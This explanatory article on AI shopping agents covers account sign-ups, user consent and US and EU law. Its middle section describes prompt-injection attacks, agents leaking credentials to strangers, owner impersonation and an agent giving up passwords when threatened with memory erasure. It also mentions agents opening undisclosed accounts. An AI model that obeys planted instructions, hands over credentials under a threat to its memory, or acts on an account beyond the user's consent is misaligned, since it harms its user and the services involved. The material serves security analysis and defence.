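Ana's agent could have an undisclosed second customer account, a declared agent account or a role within her existing account. The shop's log might record its order in one of these ways:

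```
Second customer account:  customer=ana2   order=lenses  total=$98
Declared agent account:   customer=ana-agent  type=agent  responsible=ana
                          order=lenses  total=$98
Authorised-user role:     customer=ana  user=ana-agent  role=buyer
                          order=lenses  total=$84
```

| | Undisclosed second account | Declared agent account | Authorised-user role |
|---|---|---|---|
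| What the shop knows | It appears to have a new customer | An agent placed the order, and Ana is responsible for it | The agent placed the order for Ana |
| Prescription and discount | Missing | Missing, unless the shop links the account to Ana's | Available if the role includes them |
| Who can recover the account | Whoever controls the email address | Ana, if the shop accepts her as the responsible person | Ana, because the account is hers |
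| How she ends the agent's access | She has to find the account and get into it | She closes the agent's account | She removes the agent from her account |
| What the shop has to build | Nothing | A way to register agents | Roles with different permissions |

An agent would probably choose the undisclosed account because it is the only kind that works at any shop today, but it misleads the shop about who opened it. OpenAI prohibits people from using ChatGPT agent to impersonate someone without consent or to conceal the role of AI in an interaction. Registering an account in Ana's name without her approval comes close to impersonation. Even with her approval, the agent could break the rule on concealment, for instance by declaring on the form that a human was filling it in.

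The authorised-user role suits the lens order best. It is like a second user on a company's supplier account, who can place orders but can't change the password or the owner's details. The shop can tell Ana and the agent apart, as in the delegation described earlier, and doesn't need a second copy of her prescription. The role wouldn't enforce her $90 limit unless the shop also let her set a spending limit.

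A declared account makes more sense where an agent takes part under its own name, as ScuttleBot does on GitHub. At the lens shop, a declared account would solve the attribution problem, but it would still have no prescription on file.

OpenAI's plan to give each dot its own email address could support any of the three. In the company's examples, a person forwards a quote to the dot and asks how it compares with others, or copies the dot in on a discussion about a meeting time. OpenAI didn't present the address as a way to register for services, but an address that accepts forwarded quotes could probably also receive verification links, unless OpenAI filters them out.

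If Ana's dot signed up with only its own email address, it would create an undisclosed second account, and resetting the password would depend on a mailbox that OpenAI runs. The dot could instead register as an agent, with its own address for messages and Ana's for recovery. If the shop offered an authorised-user role, Ana could add the dot to her existing account by entering its address on the settings page and choosing what it may do. The dot would then accept an invitation from the shop, and Ana could remove its access from the same page.

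The addresses might help shops recognise dots if OpenAI used a distinctive domain for them. A shop could then offer a suitable role or ask the owner to confirm a sign-up. It could also refuse every address on that domain, as some large sellers already refuse purchases by agents. OpenAI says it is working with more website providers so that dots can use sites without a plugin. This work could remove one reason for dots to open new accounts if it gave them a reliable way into existing ones.

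### What consent does a sign-up need?

Ana's request for lenses isn't consent to a new account, because she asked for one delivery and an account creates a lasting relationship with the shop. Before the agent signs her up, she should know that it plans to open an account, why her existing one won't do, and what will remain after the delivery.

OpenAI's guide for developers has rules for logging in and for several steps of signing up, although none of its lists mentions opening an account. An agent may log in to a site that the person asked it to visit if the original instruction explicitly allowed it to log in. Signing up involves several actions with stricter rules. The agent has to ask just before it represents the person to a third party, solves a CAPTCHA (a test meant to distinguish humans from software) or subscribes to notifications. It also needs specific approval to type contact or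 medical details into a form because, under the guide, typing counts as sending. Some websites do collect what visitors type before they submit the form.

The guide also tells developers never to let an agent guess sensitive data. If the shop's form requires a date of birth that Ana hasn't provided, the agent must ask her for it, even if the form would accept any adult's birthday.

She wouldn't have to answer a separate question about each of these. The guide allows an agent to group several well-defined actions into one confirmation, provided that they are about to happen and that it explains what data will go to whom and why. For the lens shop, a good confirmation might look like this:

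```
OPEN A NEW ACCOUNT AT THE LENS SHOP?

Reason              No saved login found for this shop
Existing account    Sign in instead, if you have one
Account email       Ana's own address, also used for recovery
Data for the shop   Name, address, prescription
Terms               Link to the full text
Marketing emails    Off
Card                Use once, do not store
After delivery      Ask whether to keep or delete the account

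[Sign in instead]   [Create account]   [Cancel]
```

Ana would choose "Sign in instead" and wouldn't need the rest. If she did want a new account, she could recover it without the agent because it would use her own address. She would still have to approve the purchase separately, since it might cost more than she expected without her returning-customer discount.

People can also set a rule in advance. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a dot never to make a purchase, start a free trial or sign up for a subscription without explicit approval. That covers the sign-ups most likely to cost money, but a dot could still open an ordinary free customer account without breaking the rule's wording, much as the agent at PocketOS stayed within a rule that mentioned only git commands. Adding "or open any account in my name" would cover those accounts too. The rule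 still works only if the agent follows it, so Ana should also check for unexpected welcome messages in any mailbox the agent uses.

Ana's approval covers only her own identity. June Chong had no connection to the person who probably put her photos on MoltMatch, and that person could not consent for her. If the lens shop offered $10 for referring a friend, Ana couldn't authorise her agent to register her brother and collect the money without his agreement.

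## How can outsiders misuse the access an agent holds?

An outsider can use Ana's lens shop account without her password by influencing the agent that is already signed in to it. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text that the model follows as if it came from Ana. OpenAI points out that this adds a new threat to familiar ones on the web, such as phishing and browser exploits, because the attacker targets the agent that operates the browser.

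### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of problem long before language models could use a browser. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer who had no permission to change those records entered the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

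Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate access for someone who has none. The permission check correctly established that the compiler could write to that folder, but it didn't cover whose request the compiler was carrying out. If an outsider gets Ana's agent to order lenses for a stranger, the shop is in the same position. It correctly confirms that the session belongs to Ana's account, but it doesn't check who asked for the order.

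A programmer could fix the compiler by making it use a customer's own permissions to open any file that customer names. That fix depends on identifying who made each request. A language model can't reliably distinguish Ana's message from a stranger's product review, so *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

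### A hostile page on the way to the lens shop

Suppose Ana's agent looks at a price comparison site before it orders. Someone has hidden text on the page, invisible to people, that directs agents to a fraudster's copy of the lens shop. Four things have to happen before Ana loses any money:

1. The agent opens the page. It wouldn't do so if it went straight to the shop.
2. The model follows the hidden text instead of ignoring or reporting it.
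3. The agent has something the fraudster can use. A password manager would refuse to fill in Ana's login at the wrong web address, but a card number in the agent's memory would work there.
4. Nobody stops the payment. Ana might notice an unfamiliar shop name in an approval prompt, or her bank might decline the charge.

The third condition depends on how the developer built the agent. For *Can AI shopping agents be trusted*, a developer at the security company F-Secure built a test agent that kept the user's credit card, birth date and part of their Social Security number in its memory. The developer also left the agent's instructions vague, believing that many real shopping agents would have similarly permissive ones.

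A fake shop may deceive an agent without using hidden text. Gülen (2025) reported that a security firm found AI browsers would give payment details to fake stores.

The attacker could also leave the agent on the genuine shop's site and have it send an extra box to another address. The password manager wouldn't help, because the agent would already be logged in.

### Okta's tests of agents that held credentials

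Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested how OpenClaw agents handle passwords and tokens. They work for Okta, which sells identity software, including a product for controlling agents that their article advertises. They ran the agents on different language models and tried persuasion as well as direct and indirect prompt injection. Three of the leaks involved models that they name:

| Model | Situation | What the agent gave away |
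|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, a model built without the usual safeguards | The user asked it to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website | Email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, all in the form's email field |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The testers told it to act as a helpdesk administrator, on a Mac whose owner had chosen "always allow" for some stored passwords | A Wi-Fi password, sent through the chat app Telegram |
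| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account, and the agent had full access to the computer | An OAuth token, visible in a screenshot |

The agent at the pie shop entered every credential it had into a form that asked for routine customer details, even though nobody had attacked the agent. If Ana's agent ran on the same uncensored model, an ordinary sign-up form could expose her accounts, but few people would choose such a model for shopping.

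The Sonnet 4.6 case is more relevant to people who use mainstream products. The agent agreed to keep the token out of Telegram and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. The attacker then restarted the agent, which wiped the conversation, and asked for a picture of the screen. After the restart, the agent had no record that the picture contained a secret. Better resistance to hidden text would not have prevented the attack, because the messages came through the owner's account and the agent could not distinguish the attacker from the owner.

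The safeguards did work in some tests. Agents running on Claude models often recognised malicious requests, especially after several attempts, and remained cautious for the rest of the chat. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. But another agent that had become suspicious refused even to explain how the system stored a session token until it was reminded that this was public information. In another test, an agent handed over a token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

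Kirk and Daly don't report how many attempts each leak took, so their tests show that these leaks can happen but not how often. They recommend restricting what agents can reach, and Okta sells products that do this. The test results still support the recommendation, because an agent can't leak a credential it never had.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

Shapira and colleagues studied agents that dealt with many people at once. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents fail, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run any command on its own machine.

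The agents did most of what strangers asked if the request didn't look harmful. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash, which ran on Kimi, returned the senders and subjects of 124 messages, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another Kimi agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank details. A stranger could try the same with Ana's agent by asking for "the last order confirmation", which would contain her home address and perhaps her prescription.

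Agents were also poor at recognising their owners. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but that protects only one platform, so an agent that also takes instructions by email would need another check there.

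The longest-lasting attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. When the researcher pointed Ash to the document, Ash followed the new rules, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted. If Ana's agent saved a link like this while ordering her lenses, an outsider who could edit the document could change what the agent did on next month's order.

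Other attacks failed. An agent decoded instructions disguised as meaningless characters and refused to spread them. It also rejected commands inside an image and more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags. Both Claude agents refused to believe an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. However, they checked the claim by asking that same Discord account, so if the email had been genuine, they would have trusted the impostor and locked out their owner.

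The study wasn't designed to measure how often attacks succeed, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. Its results also can't be used to rank the two models, because different agents faced different attacks. The worst failures above involved Kimi, but the Claude agents also ran commands and handled files for strangers.

### Hannah Fry's agent and "George"

The British mathematician Hannah Fry gave an OpenClaw agent called Cass a real credit card for a video about AI agents. She built Cass with Brendan Maginnis, chief executive of Sourcery AI, and an engineer. When they asked Cass to buy fifty paperclips, anti-bot checks blocked every attempt, and the agent ran up more than $100 in model fees, according to de Boer in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*. In *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, tapen explains that the bill was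 so high because Cass sent its entire chat history to the model for each decision.

Fry then used a second phone number to pose as a stranger named George. The team had told Cass not to share anything confidential with George, according to Highload's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку — і злив усі паролі незнайомцю після погрози*. George said Cass's memory would be erased unless it revealed everything. Cass gave up its API keys, usernames and passwords, and posted them on a public website.

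The test shows that an instruction to keep secrets can fail against a simple threat. Limiting the card wouldn't have contained the damage, because the stranger also obtained passwords to other services. But this was one staged test, and none of these reports names the model Cass used, so the result doesn't indicate how current products would respond.

Maginnis blamed a "lethal trifecta" of private information, internet access and instructions from untrusted sources. Ana's agent has all three when it reads customer reviews while signed in to her account.

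### How often prompt injections succeed

Developers now publish test results, and the rates have fallen quickly. The table takes its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model, 2026 | Test | Success rate |
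|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 scenarios for browser agents | 0% |
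| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Instructions hidden in material that the agent processes, average across OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model is safer. Results for a single model also vary widely by setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed in a graphical interface, which is much more like a lens shop's website.

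When OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, tried to override Sol's instructions directly, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in content such as emails and web pages succeeded about 75 times as often. These hidden instructions are the main danger to Ana, because she has no reason to attack her own agent.

Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents face. Real attackers also look for methods that the tests omit. LayerX, a security firm, got six AI browser tools to reveal sensitive data by presenting the theft as part of a game, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026). LayerX had informed the makers by January 2026, so its results concern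 older versions. OpenAI fixed the problem, while Anthropic's attempted fix failed, according to LayerX.

A model can also get better at resisting hidden instructions while getting worse at judging people's claims. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, but that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Such a model might ignore instructions hidden in a review but believe a stranger who says that Ana has approved a new delivery address.

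### Why a 1% success rate can still matter

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension and describes the remaining risk as meaningful. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Success rate per hostile encounter | 10 encounters | 50 encounters | 200 encounters |
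|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 87% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the success rate stays the same and that encounters are independent, so resisting one attack doesn't change the chance of resisting the next. The second assumption often fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for that older model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do. The 87% figure may therefore be too high when one attacker keeps trying similar tricks.

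The calculation also counts only hostile encounters, and most pages are harmless. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack and Ana's agent reads 500 pages a week. It would meet about 2.6 attacks a year. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success that year would be about 2.6%. An agent that answers email from strangers would probably meet far more attacks than one that visits a few familiar shops.

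An attacker can accept a much lower success rate than Ana can. If a million agents read the same hostile page, a 1% success rate means an average of 10,000 successes, whether or not the encounters are independent. But agents running on the same model may well react to the page in the same way, so the actual number could be close to zero or many times 10,000.

### What an attacker gains from each credential

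The harm from a successful attack depends largely on what the agent holds.

| Credential | What an attacker can do with it | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Password for the lens shop | Sign in, order on the stored card, lock Ana out, and try the password at other sites | A second factor, if the shop uses one, and a different password at every site |
| Open session at the shop | Order on the stored card, read her prescription and often change the delivery address | The session's expiry, and any action for which the shop asks for the password again |
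| Token with permission to read the prescription and place orders | Read the prescription and place orders, but not change the address or password | The token's scope and expiry date, though not a spending limit unless the shop adds one |
| Single-use payment token | Make one payment, with no access to the account | The amount and the shop, if the token specifies them |

Revoking a stolen credential protects Ana only if she does it before the thief uses it. From July to November 2026, researchers led by HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing bait credentials. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case, thieves obtained a couple of hundred Amazon cloud keys and tested some of them within hours. The keys leaked from companies that processed the prompts, so a password that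 Ana pastes into a chat can leak even if her agent works correctly. People who host their own agent can also expose credentials themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning that outsiders can read an OpenClaw bot's configuration if its owner leaves the control page open to the internet.

An attacker who steers the agent doesn't need a copy of any credential. A hijacked agent can still place orders in an open session even if the user's password is hidden from the model or held by a credential custodian, which uses it on the agent's behalf. A single-use payment token limits the damage whether an attacker steals it or steers the agent, because it works for only one payment.

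### Reducing the chance or reducing the loss

Some defences make an attack less likely to succeed. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate models that look for signs of an attack, and Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, as PYMNTS reports. In the February tests, safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts by about a quarter. Checking a sender's permanent ID and sending the agent straight to the lens shop instead of through a search also reduce the chance of a successful attack.

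Other defences reduce the damage a successful attack can do. They include access tokens with narrow permissions, payment limits, short sessions and a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to Ana's email or bank. They work even if the model fails completely, and they can protect her against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a successful attack would cost Ana $2,000 through her stored card, and the chance of one in a year is the 2.6% calculated above. Her expected loss is $52. Halving the model's failure rate would reduce that to about $26. Replacing the stored card with a single-use payment token limited to $90 would reduce it to $2.34, even if the model didn't improve. These figures leave out her prescription, address and email, which a payment limit doesn't protect.

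Ana could also separate the three parts of Maginnis's trifecta by using two agents. The first, which isn't signed in anywhere, would read reviews and compare prices. Ana would then choose the lenses herself and give the second, signed-in agent only the address of the product page. A hostile review could still mislead the first agent about which lenses to recommend, but that agent couldn't spend her money. The second agent would read only the shop's own pages, though these may include customer reviews.

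## What do websites and the law allow an agent to do in a person's name?

Ana can let her agent use her account at the lens shop, but the account is on the shop's computers and subject to its terms. If the shop objects to agents, her permission may not be enough. In the US, whether her permission is enough depends on which law the shop invokes and, so far, on whose computer connects to the shop's. Other rules determine whether Ana has to honour an order she didn't want, and who bears the loss once the money has left her account.

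### Facebook and the safe deposit box

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. For years the leading case on borrowed access was Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. In one promotion, users clicked a button labelled "Yes, I do!", and Power sent invitations to their friends through Facebook's servers. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power worked around Facebook's technical barriers and carried on.

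The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted that users had consented, Courthouse News reported. But the court held in *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), the same case under another defendant's name, that their consent was not enough once Facebook had objected, and that Power broke the law only by continuing after it received Facebook's letter.

The judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The legal commentary *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) explains that the borrower needs permission from both the friend and the bank. If the same reasoning applied with Ana as the friend and the lens shop as the bank, the company behind her agent would break the law by continuing to use her account after the shop had told it to stay away.

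### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon relied on that reasoning when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

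Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human shopper. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

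On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, relying on Power Ventures. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site, and from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

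On 4 August the same court threw the injunction out. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person or a company. They treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

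The judges didn't overrule Power Ventures, but they pointed out that the earlier court had concentrated on authorisation and assumed that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping an agent access the store. In terms of the safe deposit box, only the customer entered the bank, while Perplexity advised her on what to do there.

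Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reasonably summarises the result as barring Amazon from using computer crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine, but the court was more cautious. It limited its holding to the facts before it and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, because they didn't need to.

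The ruling may not protect agents that work from a remote machine. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse's browser both make such connections. The maker of Ana's agent has a much better argument under this ruling if the agent orders her lenses through the extension in her own Chrome browser than if it orders them from a company's data centre, though Ana would probably notice no difference.

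On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about its servers.

In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the amended claims but let Amazon pursue those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Amazon still has to prove them. The device could matter because the August decision depended on which computers contacted Amazon.

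### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon can also block an agent without going to court. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Meta's Muse, which had launched less than two weeks earlier. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up telling them that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

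Amazon objected that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords, but this doesn't address the objection to storing them, because Meta still keeps them on a machine it runs. On identification, Meta's own engineers had written that Muse's activity appears to websites as the user's.

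Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) adds that Amazon called this opt-in approach standard practice. Yet Amazon's own tool for buying from other retailers lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon's agent can therefore visit a shop until the shop objects, which is closer to what Meta did than to the prior agreement Amazon wants Meta to get.

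Competition matters to both Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity said agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows its users, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Few people yet let agents make the purchase, so blocking them costs Amazon little for now. If more people do, an agent that Amazon blocks could buy from another retailer.

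The Ninth Circuit wrote that a ban on Comet "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's account of the technology in court, argues more broadly that large companies use the CFAA to bully newcomers who build tools for users.

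Amazon's security concerns are real, but they are a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to exclude them. A shop that can recognise an agent could let it order lenses and stop it from changing the delivery address. However, Amazon would have used that identification to shut Comet out, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to provide it. Agents could sign their requests cryptographically, but that alone wouldn't remove Perplexity's reason to refuse.

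### What the shop can do to Ana

The August ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what this means for Perplexity's customers. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with those customers.

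A website can win a breach of contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In 2022, the data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over its collection of public profiles. It then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

A lens shop is unlikely to sue Ana over one $84 order, because it could hardly show any damage. It is more likely to close her account. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts in the Comet dispute before reversing course, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. If the shop's terms prohibit agents, Ana risks losing her order history and the prescription on file.

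### When the agent's order binds her

A shop that welcomes agents still needs to know that their orders are valid, and US law partly settles this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did. Ana therefore can't escape an order merely because software placed it.

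A person can still dispute that an order placed by an agent was hers. Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the drafters' comments treat the use of a tool as the user's own act. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person.

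Courts use two tests to decide whether a human agent has authority to act for another person, called the principal. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes the agent may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as agents. Lawyers can apply the two tests to AI only by analogy, and the result could depend on whether a court accepts that analogy or treats the AI as an instrument.

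| What the agent does | If it is Ana's tool | If courts apply the tests for human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the right lenses for $84 | Binds her | Binds her, through actual authority |
| Spends $140 through her account | Probably binds her | No actual authority, but probably apparent authority, because she supplied the login and the shop never saw her limit |
| Opens a second account with its own email address | Arguably binds her | Probably doesn't bind her unless she later accepts it |

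The right-hand column follows from ordinary agency law, but applying that law to AI agents is still a matter of argument. In the last row, Ana has never communicated with the shop about the new account, so there is little basis for apparent authority.

UETA also has a rule on errors, but it offers limited help with mistakes made by agents. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report it promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. But the rule covers errors "made by the individual", and the drafters' comments leave mistakes by electronic agents mostly to the general law of mistake. Under that law, Ana would usually have to show that the shop caused the error or had reason to know of it. Most shops also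 display the cart before payment, which counts as a chance to correct errors.

### Terms accepted during an unrequested sign-up

If an agent ticks "I agree" on a form its user never asked it to fill in, it may commit the user to arbitration, marketing emails or automatic renewals. US courts generally enforce online terms if the site gives reasonably clear notice of them and the customer does something that unambiguously shows agreement, but in this case only the agent saw the notice.

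If the agent had authority to open the account, a court would probably treat the agent's notice of the terms as Ana's. If it had no authority, she has a good argument that she never agreed. The shop could answer that she chose a tool that clicks buttons and should bear the consequences. That argument would be stronger if she had told the agent to "join other platforms", as Jack Luo told his, than if she had told it "Reorder my lenses".

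Ana's response when she learns of the account may matter more. A person who learns the important facts about an unauthorised act and then accepts its benefit can ratify it, making it as binding as if she had approved it beforehand. Ratification normally covers the whole transaction, so if Ana finds out about the account and wears the lenses anyway, she may have trouble keeping the discount while rejecting the arbitration clause. To preserve her objection, she should promptly tell the shop that she didn't authorise the account and offer to return the lenses unopened.

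### Who bears an unwanted payment in the US

Whether an order is valid is a separate question from whether the payment was authorised, and US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If a thief used Ana's lost debit card, she would owe at most $50, provided she told the bank within two business days of learning of the loss. After that, her maximum can rise to $500, and she can lose more if she does not report a fraudulent transfer on her statement for over 60 days.

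If a consumer gives someone her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who spends more than the cardholder allowed, and the cardholder is fully liable. If Ana pasted her debit card number into the chat and told the agent to spend no more than $90, the bank could rely on this rule if the agent spent $140.

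Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also limits liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use more narrowly. The person using the card must have no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder must receive no benefit. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot charge fuel to its card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because giving him the card had made him appear authorised to the fuel sellers. An agent with a $90 limit that sellers can't see is in much the same position as the pilot.

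Neither regulation's definition mentions software agents, which leaves room for dispute. The bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different law, so Ana made the payment herself and no other person was involved. If the agent charged the card stored at the lens shop, Ana could argue that she gave it her shop password rather than her card. A shop password isn't obviously a means of access to her bank account, so the rule about handing over access may not apply. She would still have to show that she received no benefit, which is difficult if she keeps the lenses.

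Disconnecting the agent from the shop doesn't notify the bank. If Ana wants protection against further charges, she should tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorised and ask for a new card number, since the bank can't distinguish the agent's payments from hers.

### The European link to amount and payee

EU law puts more of the protection before the payment. The second Payment Services Directive generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the technical rules also require the bank to show the payer the amount and payee and to create a code that becomes invalid if either changes.

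Suppose Ana lived in Dublin and approved €84 to the lens shop on her phone. Nobody could use that approval to charge €140 or pay another shop. The approval wouldn't reveal a wrong lens power, because the code isn't linked to what is in the cart. Banks may skip the check for many payments under €30, for payees that the customer has listed as trusted and for some payments that they rate as low-risk. An agent could therefore pay a trusted shop without Ana seeing a prompt.

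A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. But the customer bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials, and a bank could argue that giving them to an agent qualifies.

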